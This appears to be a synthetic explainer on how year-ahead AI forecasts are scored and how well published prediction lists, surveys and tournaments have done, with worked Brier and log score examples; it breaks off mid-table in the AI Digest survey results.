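# How well year-ahead AI forecasts have done, and how to allow for surprises such as Sora

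## What is a year-ahead AI forecast, and how is it scored?

A year-ahead AI forecast is a dated prediction of what will happen in artificial intelligence within about twelve months. Journalists, investors, researchers and forecasting platforms publish them every year, on subjects from test scores and company revenues to new laws and cyberattacks. Some forecasters grade their own predictions a year later. How much a grade means depends on the form of the forecast and on the scoring rules, which must be written before the outcome is known.

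Forecasts have the most trouble with releases that few people expected, such as OpenAI's Sora, a model that turned written descriptions into video. OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024 and launched a second version, with its own app, on 30 September 2025 (OpenAI, *Sora 2 is here*, 2025). OpenAI closed the app on 26 April 2026, and its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September 2026 as the date access ends for outside developers.

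### Four kinds of forecast

The simplest kind of forecast is a list of predictions without probabilities. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from the annual State of AI Report, lists nine, including that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule for purchases by AI agents. A year later, the editors mark each prediction as a hit, a partial hit or a miss. Without probabilities, readers can't tell which predictions the editors considered nearly certain and which they considered unlikely, and a miss on either counts the same.

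Other forecasts attach a probability to a yes/no question. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium by the end of 2025. The median respondent gave this a 60% chance, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and it happened.

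The same survey asked for numbers, such as the best AI score by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The median answer was 40%, and the true value was 40.7%. A single number doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, so some surveys ask for a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% intervals on thirty questions about AI in 2027 and 2030.

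Some forecasts are written as scenarios. The best-known recent one, *AI 2027*, is a story with dates attached, in which AI systems take over AI research and capabilities surge. A scenario is useful for thinking through how one event might lead to another, but it is hard to score as a whole, because a story of twenty steps, each 90% likely given the steps before it, comes true in full only 12% of the time. A grader has to split it into separate statements and devise a test for each. For example, in *AI 2027*, AI systems in late 2026 can do everything a computer science degree teaches, and two fair-minded graders could easily disagree about whether that has happened.

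### Resolution

Forecasters call the decision on what happened, by rules fixed in advance, the resolution of a question. Two old entries from the State of AI Report show how much depends on wording. In 2018 the editors predicted that deep learning would continue "to dominate the discussion without major alternatives appearing." A year later they gave themselves a partial hit and added that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this". In 2021 they predicted that the market value of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, would reach 500 billion dollars. On 3 October 2022 it was about 165 billion, so the prediction was a miss, and anybody who repeats the check will get the same answer. (The scorecard for 2027 has an entry that reads simply "AGI 2027", for artificial general intelligence, a term with no agreed definition.)

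Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, asks question writers in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to define every term, name an authoritative source and add a fallback in case that source stops publishing. The guidelines also include a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether its criteria were met. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" would probably fail, because a clairvoyant would first have to ask what counts as a goal. Metaculus suggests replacing a big, vague question like this with several narrow ones.

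Even carefully worded questions can be hard to score. Binksmith and colleagues asked for the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems. They did not count the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for its o3 model, because o3 had taken the best of five attempts at each problem. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the risk framework that four of their questions relied on. The organisers said in May that they would have to declare two of the four ambiguous, one on persuasion and one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In the final results, only the persuasion question is void, and the other counts as a yes.

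The date can matter as much as the definition. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group paid forecasters to predict the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems, as of 30 June 2022. They predicted 12.7%. A result of 50.3% came out on the day of the deadline, which *AI forecasting one year in* describes as a coincidence. If it had come out a day later, the same forecast would have looked far better.

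### Calibration and base rates

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and so on. Checking this takes many resolved questions, grouped by the probability stated. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau this way. When forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Rain was more common when they gave it a higher chance, but they were too confident, and Brier recommended that they adjust their scale.

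A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. In Brier's smaller example of ten forecasts, it rained three times, so the base rate (how often events of that kind have happened) was 30%. Someone who said "30%" all ten times would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, if four in ten questions on an AI survey usually resolve yes, a respondent can answer 40% to every question and be calibrated without indicating which ones will. To be informative, a forecaster has to move away from the base rate, towards 0% or 100%, on the right questions.

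### The Brier score and the log score

Scoring rules combine calibration and informativeness into one number. Let p be the probability the forecaster gave the event, and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise.

Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −log₂(probability given to the outcome that occurred)

Both scores are penalties, so lower is better, and a scorer averages them over all questions. With base-2 logarithms, the log score is measured in bits, and a 50% forecast scores 1 bit whether or not the event happens. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 93% chance, another gives it 60%, and it does not happen. Their Brier scores are 0.93² = 0.86 and 0.60² = 0.36. They gave 7% and 40% to the event not happening, so their log scores are −log₂ 0.07 = 3.8 bits and −log₂ 0.40 = 1.3 bits.

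| Probability given to the event | Event happens: Brier | Event happens: log | No event: Brier | No event: log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0.005 | 0.10 bits | 0.86 | 3.8 bits |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.74 bits | 0.36 | 1.3 bits |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 bits | 0.25 | 1.0 bits |

Raising a forecast from 60% to 93% improves the score a little if the event happens and worsens it a lot if it doesn't. The change improves the expected score only if the event's real chance is above about 77% under the Brier score, or about 80% under the log score.

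Why square the gap, when the plain distance between p and y is simpler? Because the plain distance rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes 60% would minimise the expected distance by announcing 100%. With the square, if the forecaster's real belief is q, the expected penalty for announcing p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and this is smallest when p equals q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule with this property strictly proper: honesty is the forecaster's only best strategy. The log score has the property too. Brier's own motive was practical, since he had watched weather forecasters hedge and play the system to please whatever scheme their employer used.

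The Brier and log scores can still rank forecasters differently. Suppose nineteen of twenty events happen, and one forecaster gave each event 99.9% while another gave each 80%. The first has the better Brier score (0.05 against 0.07), but the second has the better log score (0.42 bits against 0.50), because the one event that didn't happen adds about ten bits to the first forecaster's total. If an event given a probability of zero happens, the log penalty is infinite, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the log score. The log score seems the better guide for a topic where rare big misses matter most, although one careless 0.1% forecast can then outweigh a year of good ones.

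The term q(1 − q) in the formula above doesn't depend on the forecaster at all. It measures how uncertain the question was to begin with: largest for even chances, near zero for foregone conclusions. For this reason NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, advises against comparing Brier scores from different sets of questions. A fairer figure is the skill score, the share by which a forecaster improves on a standard reference such as the base rate. In Brier's ten rain forecasts the constant 30% scores 0.21 and the actual forecasts 0.095, so the skill score is 1 − 0.095/0.21, or 55%. (Brier's paper has 0.42 and 0.19 because he added up the penalties for "rain" and "no rain"; most people now count only one of them.)

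The score also depends on which of a forecaster's predictions is used. Metaculus forecasts change daily and become more accurate as the outcome becomes clearer. A commenter on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* pointed out that the site by default scored the last forecast before resolution, which gives a lower Brier score than counting forecasts from the whole time the question was open. A year-ahead score should use only the forecast from the start of the year.

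### Checking intervals

The basic check on numerical forecasts is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the forecast intervals. For 90% intervals, it should be about nine in ten. With few questions, coverage is weak evidence, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster with ten independent questions will miss two or more about a quarter of the time. In Steinhardt's contest, two of the four results for 2022 landed in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. If the questions were independent, chance alone would put two or more of four results outside 90% intervals about 5% of the time. AI questions are not independent, because a year of fast progress pushes results on many benchmarks above their intervals together.

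Carlini found a way to detect overconfidence before a question is resolved. One of his questions asked what share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. The respondents' intervals were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them can contain the true value, whatever it turns out to be. Respondents could have answered "0 to 100%", the interval equivalent of always stating the base rate. That answer is certain to be right but useless, so a score must also take width into account. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a proper score that does this, the continuous ranked probability score. It adds up the Brier score for "the value will be at most x" over every possible x, and so penalizes both misplaced distributions and needlessly wide ones.

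### Superforecasters and prediction markets

Superforecasters are people whom researchers selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. They usually start with a base rate and then adjust it, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024) explains. To estimate the chance of a ceasefire in a war two years old, a forecaster might look up what share of past wars that had lasted two years stopped in the third, then adjust that figure slightly for the state of the peace talks. Researchers often use superforecasters as the benchmark for other forecasters, including AI systems. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically detectable difference in accuracy between several AI systems and superforecasters. The institute had last collected superforecasters'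 predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay a fixed sum, such as one dollar, if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of 30 cents then implies a probability of about 30%. Polymarket uses real money, while Manifold uses play money. Prices move with the news, so the change in price after a surprise shows how much it changed people's minds. After the Sora preview, a Manifold market on whether AI would be able to make a good full-length film by 2028 went from about 30% to about 40%. Metaculus collects probabilities from its members without any trading, combines them, and keeps a track record for each participant.

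A market can also cover a whole range of values. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* is about the top score on the hardest part of FrontierMath at the end of 2026. In February 2026 its traders thought a score between 60 and 70% was most likely, with a 26% chance, and gave a score of 90% or more a 4% chance.

### Three senses of surprise

Surprise can be measured exactly as the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave an outcome beforehand, which is the same as the log score. On that market's prices, a Tier 4 score of 90% or more carries 4.6 bits of surprise, somewhat more than four heads in a row from a fair coin. An outcome given a 1% chance carries 6.6 bits. Surprise depends on the forecaster, so a release can carry six bits for the public and one bit for the engineers who built it.

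A logarithmic score works well for an event that forecasters considered and gave a low probability, such as the MATH result of 2022. It can't score an event that nobody asked about, because there is no probability to take the logarithm of. The survey for 2025 had questions on five benchmarks, OpenAI's risk ratings, company revenue and public concern, but none on video, so the Sora app's success or failure could not affect any respondent's score.

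Sometimes an event that everybody expects arrives early. Some people answered that survey's question about FrontierMath scores at the end of 2025 before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and o3's reported 24% passed their median forecast within weeks. The final comparison of 40% with 40.7% doesn't show this. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 ranked forecasters answered after the announcement. Scores on yes/no questions don't show early arrivals either, because a forecaster who gave 90% to "by 31 December" gets the same score whether the event happens in January or in the last week of the year.

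An expected event may also happen in a different form. *Hurtling through 2026* reviews an earlier prediction about whether AI could write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had found machine-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could write up the work without help. The paper calls the prediction ambiguous and, since the mathematics had been the point, "beaten in spirit". If a strict grader marks the prediction as "did not happen", a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance receives an excellent Brier score of 0.01 despite having badly underestimated the mathematics.

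## How often do annual lists of AI predictions come true?

On the longest graded record, about half the time. The investor Nathan Benaich has published the State of AI Report every autumn since 2018. By October 2026 its editors had graded 69 of their year-ahead predictions: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half. (Longer records exist for technology in general. The technology writer John Battelle (2025), in *Grading My 2025 Predictions*, traces his own yearly lists back to 2003.)

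### The State of AI Report's record

The editors aim to write predictions that anyone can check within a year, such as that a named event will happen or that a figure will reach a threshold. A partial hit gets the direction right but misses a specific condition, for instance because the event was smaller than predicted or a different company was responsible.

| Edition | Hits | Partial hits | Misses | Strict hit rate | Rate with half credit |
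|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| All | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

Much of the spread between years could be luck. The 75% for 2019 is based on six predictions, and would have been 58% if one hit had been a miss. In the 2025 edition, only two of ten predictions were full hits. If the predictions are independent, a forecaster with a long-run hit rate of 48% would do that badly about 7% of the time, so one such year in eight isn't very surprising.

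The wording of the 2025 predictions also lowered their score. Four of the five partial hits joined two conditions and came true only in part. For example, the editors predicted that President Trump would issue an executive order against state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump issued an order, but the court made no such ruling. Each extra condition lowers the chance of a full hit, as each extra step does in a scenario. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), notes that the editors now grade such predictions on all their conditions and not on the easiest one. Another of the four was that opposition to data centres would sway elections in November 2026. The report came out on 8 October, so the editors had to grade that prediction before the elections.

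The editors also broke down their results by topic, but only for the 59 predictions made up to 2024. With half credit, they scored 75% on industry (products, adoption and company behaviour), 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% each on geopolitics and investment. The last two topics had only four predictions each, so one more hit in place of a miss would have raised either score to 63%. When the ten predictions from 2025 are added, using the topic labels on the editors' scorecard, industry falls to 68%, geopolitics rises to 43% and research rises to 64%. The editors conclude that they are better at predicting what the technology and its builders will do than what dealmakers and governments will do within a year, which seems plausible, though there is little evidence for it.

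### Wrong year, wrong company, wrong about investors

The editors blame their misses mainly on timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. In 2023 they predicted that somebody would spend more than a billion dollars training a single model, which also happened too late to count. A technology writer at Semafor made the same kind of error when he predicted that people would start talking to their computers in 2024 instead of clicking and typing. He still thinks this will happen, perhaps a couple of years later.

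"Right direction, wrong year" is a generous way to describe a miss, though, because a prediction without a deadline can hardly fail. The editors themselves say that a one-year deadline should count against predictions that are too early. Some of their misses also don't fit that description. In 2021 they predicted that JAX, a programming framework for machine learning, would grow from 1% to 5% of new code repositories each month. A year later it was still below 1%.

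Sometimes the editors foresaw a trend but credited the wrong company. In 2024 they predicted that Apple's strong research results would speed up the move towards personal AI that runs on a user's own device. They had treated good research papers as evidence that a good product was coming. On-device AI did gain momentum in 2025, but State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Apple* attributes this to small models that anyone could download and a new generation of chips. Apple delayed its rebuilt assistant, Siri, to 2026, and in January of that year it agreed to pay Google roughly a billion dollars a year for a model to run it.

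The editors also misjudged investors. In 2024 they expected investment in humanoid robots to trail off because companies were struggling to find customers with a real use for them. But investment rose from 1.4 billion dollars in 2024 to about 3 billion in 2025. Figure alone raised over a billion dollars at a valuation of 39 billion, fifteen times its valuation nineteen months earlier. State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* attributes the error to treating two questions as one, whether the robots will work commercially and whether investors will keep funding the attempt. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, made the same mistake. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he was satisfied with most of his earlier predictions but said he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, but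 it raised one at a valuation of over 150 billion dollars.

The Apple miss also shows how much a hit rate depends on the way an author divides up a prediction. The editors predicted in one sentence that on-device AI would gain momentum and that Apple's research would cause it, and they scored zero. As two separate predictions, the same claims would have scored one out of two, though the editors would have understood the subject no better.

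### How generous are the editors to themselves?

The State of AI Report grades its own predictions and advises readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion, but some of its full hits deserve suspicion too. The 2021 edition predicted that a small model would match the best result on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The best result was 90.88%. Google's MaxViT reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, so it met neither condition, yet the scorecard counts the prediction as a hit. The same edition predicted that AI agents would surpass humans in large and rich game environments, and the scorecard counts that as a hit because two systems "make progress in this direction".

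Two hits from the 2023 edition are also doubtful. The first was a prediction that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's top hits of 2024. To justify the hit, the editors cite "Heart on My Sleeve", which came out six months before they made the prediction, and another song that reached number 27 in Germany. The second was a prediction that a large AI company would acquire a specialist chip business. According to a note on the scorecard, the 2024 edition broadened the wording to "acquires or builds", although the editors' stated policy is never to edit a prediction after publication.

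The editors can also grade themselves strictly. In 2022 they predicted that Nvidia would announce a strategic relationship with a company working towards artificial general intelligence. Nvidia invested in several such companies, and the editors gave themselves only a partial hit because Nvidia had not chosen one.

Lowering the four doubtful hits to partial hits would reduce the strict hit rate from 48% to 42%, and the rate with half credit from 57% to 54%. Self-grading has therefore probably not changed the hit rates much. It could matter more in 2027, when the editors have to grade "AGI 2027". Lee contrasts this entry with a definition from LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. That definition requires AI to outperform the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The panel's median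 date for this is 2050. The State of AI editors have set no such test, so in a year's time they can choose one that today's systems would either pass or fail.

### MIT Technology Review

The magazine MIT Technology Review publishes a list of AI trends each January and usually begins by assessing the previous year's list. *What's next for AI in 2024* (2024) reviews four predictions for 2023. The writers counted two as right (chatbots that handle images and sound as well as text, and tough new regulation). They counted the prediction that open-source start-ups would put pressure on the big companies as half right, and thought it too soon to say whether AI had permanently changed the drug industry.

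MIT Technology Review's *What's next for AI in 2025* (2025) counted three of the four predictions on the 2024 list as correct, including one about generative video. It counted the fourth, that AI-generated election disinformation would be everywhere, as wrong because political deepfakes were "thin on the ground".

Over the two years, five predictions were right, one was half right, one was wrong and one was undecided. That is 79% with half credit for the half-right prediction and the undecided one left out. This is well above the State of AI Report's 57%, but the magazine's predictions are much easier to satisfy because most are broad trends with no threshold. One of the three successes for 2024 was "customized chatbots", by which the writers had meant tools that let people without coding skills build small chatbots. They marked it right, explaining that they had really been talking about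 agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user and had by then become the most fashionable subject in AI. A strict grader would probably not have accepted the substitution.

The two publications made seemingly opposite predictions about Nvidia. In October 2024, State of AI predicted that challengers would fail to make any meaningful dent in Nvidia's position, and a year later it marked this as correct. In January 2025, the magazine's list for the coming year included "Nvidia sees legitimate competition". Both predictions could be right, since Nvidia could face legitimate competitors without its position being meaningfully weakened.

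### People who grade themselves

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, which he has promised to review every year until 2050. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Brooks judged that the predictions had "held up pretty well", though they were a little too optimistic overall.

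Most of Brooks's predictions are unusual because they give only the earliest year in which something might happen. "NET 2028" means "no earlier than 2028", so the prediction succeeds if the event doesn't happen before then, even if it never happens. Only one of his eighteen predictions about cars has a deadline. He predicted that a major city would ban human-driven cars from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now thinks that prediction is in grave danger. One of his predictions about AI was riskier. He expected a generally agreed "next big thing" to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and large language models arrived on time, but he admits that he had no idea what it would be.

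Brooks (2026) is open about how he grades. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* settles seven more predictions before their dates arrive, including one that driverless taxis will not operate in fifty large US cities before 2028. He had meant cars with no human help, but he decided to count services like Waymo's, where remote staff can step in. This makes his prediction easier to refute, and he still expects it to hold. Another rule works in his favour. If something he expected to take much longer appears to have happened, but not in the form companies had promised, he marks it as "hemming and hawing" and does not concede a miss.

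Marcus made twenty-five predictions for 2025, sorted them into high, medium and low confidence, and a year later counted sixteen of the seventeen high-confidence ones as correct. This looks far better than the State of AI Report's record, but many of the predictions were safer. In nine of the seventeen, Marcus explicitly predicted that something would continue, such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), copyright lawsuits or weak American regulation. In others, Marcus predicted that a dramatic change would not happen, such as AI replacing a tenth of the workforce within the year. Such predictions are reasonable when many people are predicting the opposite, and Marcus was often replying to those people. They are also much more likely to come true than a prediction of a specific takeover.

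Marcus's grading of his own predictions is also open to dispute. He called his seven predictions for 2024 "pretty much right on the money", with a possible asterisk for OpenAI's o3 model. He argued that the field was still full of GPT-4-level models with incremental changes. MIT Technology Review's writers, looking back on 2024, thought that OpenAI's o1 had introduced a new paradigm and that o3 might reshape the technology permanently. In a much larger outside check, davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* used two AI systems to examine 2,218 claims from Marcus's newsletter. More of the checkable claims were right than wrong, and his specific technical criticisms did best.

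Sceptics do worse when they predict that something will change. In November 2024 the writer Ed Zitron, another critic of the AI industry, called Meta "kind of a dying company". Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, checked this against Meta's accounts and found that revenue rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025.

Enthusiasts usually predict change, and their results are more mixed. *Grading my 2024 AI predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts eight of its seventeen predictions as correct, six as incorrect and three as unclear. Five of the six errors were about how people and companies would respond to AI. For example, musicians and film artists did not protest on the scale predicted, and office workers did not become 25% faster. The venture capital firm Radical Ventures counted as correct its prediction that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance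 to the data and computing power used to train it, would turn up in robotics and biology. It also counted as correct its prediction that several serious efforts to put AI data centres in space would "take shape" in 2025. That idea had been derided, but the wording set a low bar, because an effort can take shape without launching anything. The firm conceded that AI agents for browsing the web had not caught on with the public that year.

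In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor, another LessWrong author, collects twelve predictions about 2025, mostly other people's. She marks ten as false or mostly false, one as partly correct and one as correct. The correct one was Marcus's prediction that no AI system would complete more than four of a list of ten hard tasks. Taylor warns of a selection effect, because people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive. In the same year, a sceptic scored sixteen out of seventeen and a group made up mostly of optimists scored close to zero. Judgment may explain part of that gap, but much of it comes from what each side chose to predict.

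### What is a 50% hit rate worth?

How often predictions come true depends on how often such events happen anyway. Suppose Ana predicts that twenty named start-ups will be bought, when one in ten similar start-ups is bought in a typical year. Ben predicts that twenty named companies will each release a new model, in a field where 70% of companies do so each year. Ten of each person's predictions come true, although at those rates we would expect about two of Ana's and fourteen of Ben's.

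| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of the events | 10% | 70% |
| Hits expected from picking names at random | 2 | 14 |
| Actual hits | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least ten hits by random picking | about 7 in a million | 98% |

Both have a hit rate of 50%. Ana's is extraordinary, while Ben would probably have done better by drawing names from a hat.

The State of AI editors defend their record by saying that most of their predictions are about events with low base rates, so a coin flip is the wrong comparison. Predicting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing", and they prefer predictions that are "wrong in an informative way". Their best examples support this. In October 2024 they predicted that an open-source model would beat OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so within three months, as State of AI Report's *The Calls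 We Got Right* recounts.

Safe predictions raised the editors' hit rate only slightly. In at least five of the 69 predictions, the editors said that something would not happen or would go on as before. For example, they predicted that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019 (the leader, Waymo, drove about 1.5 million). Four of the five were hits and one was a partial hit. Leaving them out lowers the strict hit rate from 48% to 45%.

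But many of the other predictions were not obviously unlikely, such as the 2018 prediction that a laboratory in China would make a significant research breakthrough within a year. Nobody wrote down a base rate at the time, and the value of the whole record depends on it. If the events had an average chance of 20%, we would expect about 14 hits, and 33 is superb. At 50%, we would expect 34 or 35. The editors now invite readers to vote on the nine open predictions for 2027, which could supply an independent estimate of the odds if they keep the votes cast before the outcomes are known.

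A hit rate also can't show whether an author is calibrated, because a list without probabilities looks the same however confident its author was. If half the predictions come true, an author who gave each one a 50% chance was perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, while one who gave each a 90% chance was badly overconfident and has a score of 0.41. Marcus's confidence levels help, but "high confidence" has no agreed value. Sixteen out of seventeen is 94%, so he was well calibrated if he meant about 95% and too cautious if he meant 80%.

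Only one of the twelve predictions that Taylor marked included a probability. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did, which gives him a Brier score of 0.36.

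## How accurate were surveys and tournaments that asked for numbers?

When a forecast is a number, a grader can measure how far off it was instead of only marking it right or wrong. Researchers have collected several large sets of such forecasts since 2021. The median forecasts were close on some AI benchmarks and much too low on others. In the largest survey that asked about 2025, the median forecast of AI companies' revenue was about half the true figure.

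### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's group set up the contest that produced the badly wrong MATH forecast. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. They gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high school to professional level), a video recognition test, and a test of whether image classifiers still work on images altered to fool them.

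| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH result came roughly three years early, since the same forecasters had expected 52% by June 2025. According to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20% by June 2022.

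The set-up may have contributed to the misses. The prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, and Samotsvety used software without that limit. It gave about a 25% chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% even in 2026, four years later.

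Some forecasters did much better the following year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own distributions for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. Their median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, which Steinhardt said at the time was too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would give about 74%.

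*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes from this experiment that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The evidence for this was then limited to Steinhardt's own two forecasts and another tournament's forecasts for 2024, which he could compare only with newer Metaculus forecasts for the same year. The results of that tournament are now available.

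### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts in the fields covered. They answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics in four stages. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the 38 of the 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The AI questions looked two to three years ahead, so they were harder than year-ahead questions.

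The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred. QuALITY is a test of reading long passages. The last row is about AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
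| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result was a surprise of 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the experts. On average, the experts gave these outcomes two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found the two groups in the same order in more recent forecasts.

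In their first round of forecasts, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. The 50.3% result came out close to the deadline for that round, and the experts may have heard of it in time, which may explain part of the initial difference between the two groups. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the later rounds.

Discussion could also make forecasts worse. One question was about the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2030. A reader of Planned Obsolescence pointed out that the experts' initial forecasts were well above the superforecasters', but the experts lowered theirs substantially after the two groups talked. The final medians were between about $100 million and $180 million. Developers have already spent more than $1 billion on a single model.

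Over all 38 questions, though, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that is not statistically significant. One explanation is that experts expected more change in their own fields than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

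The institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Both rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median did slightly better than the no-change rule, though the evidence for this is weak, and it did not beat the trend rule.

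The institute also gave the same questions to a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. Within the tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost unrelated to how much existential risk they saw by 2100.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Binksmith and colleagues' survey for AI Digest, a website of AI explainers, is a better test of year-ahead forecasting because every question resolved at the end of 2025. They recruited their 421 respondents mainly through X and a newsletter, and most were early in their careers. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance of an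 extremely bad outcome from such machines, such as human extinction.

Five questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning engineering problems, scored so that 0 is the starting code and 1 is a strong human solution. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld has more than 350 everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Another question was about the combined annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The last was about the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll.

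| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
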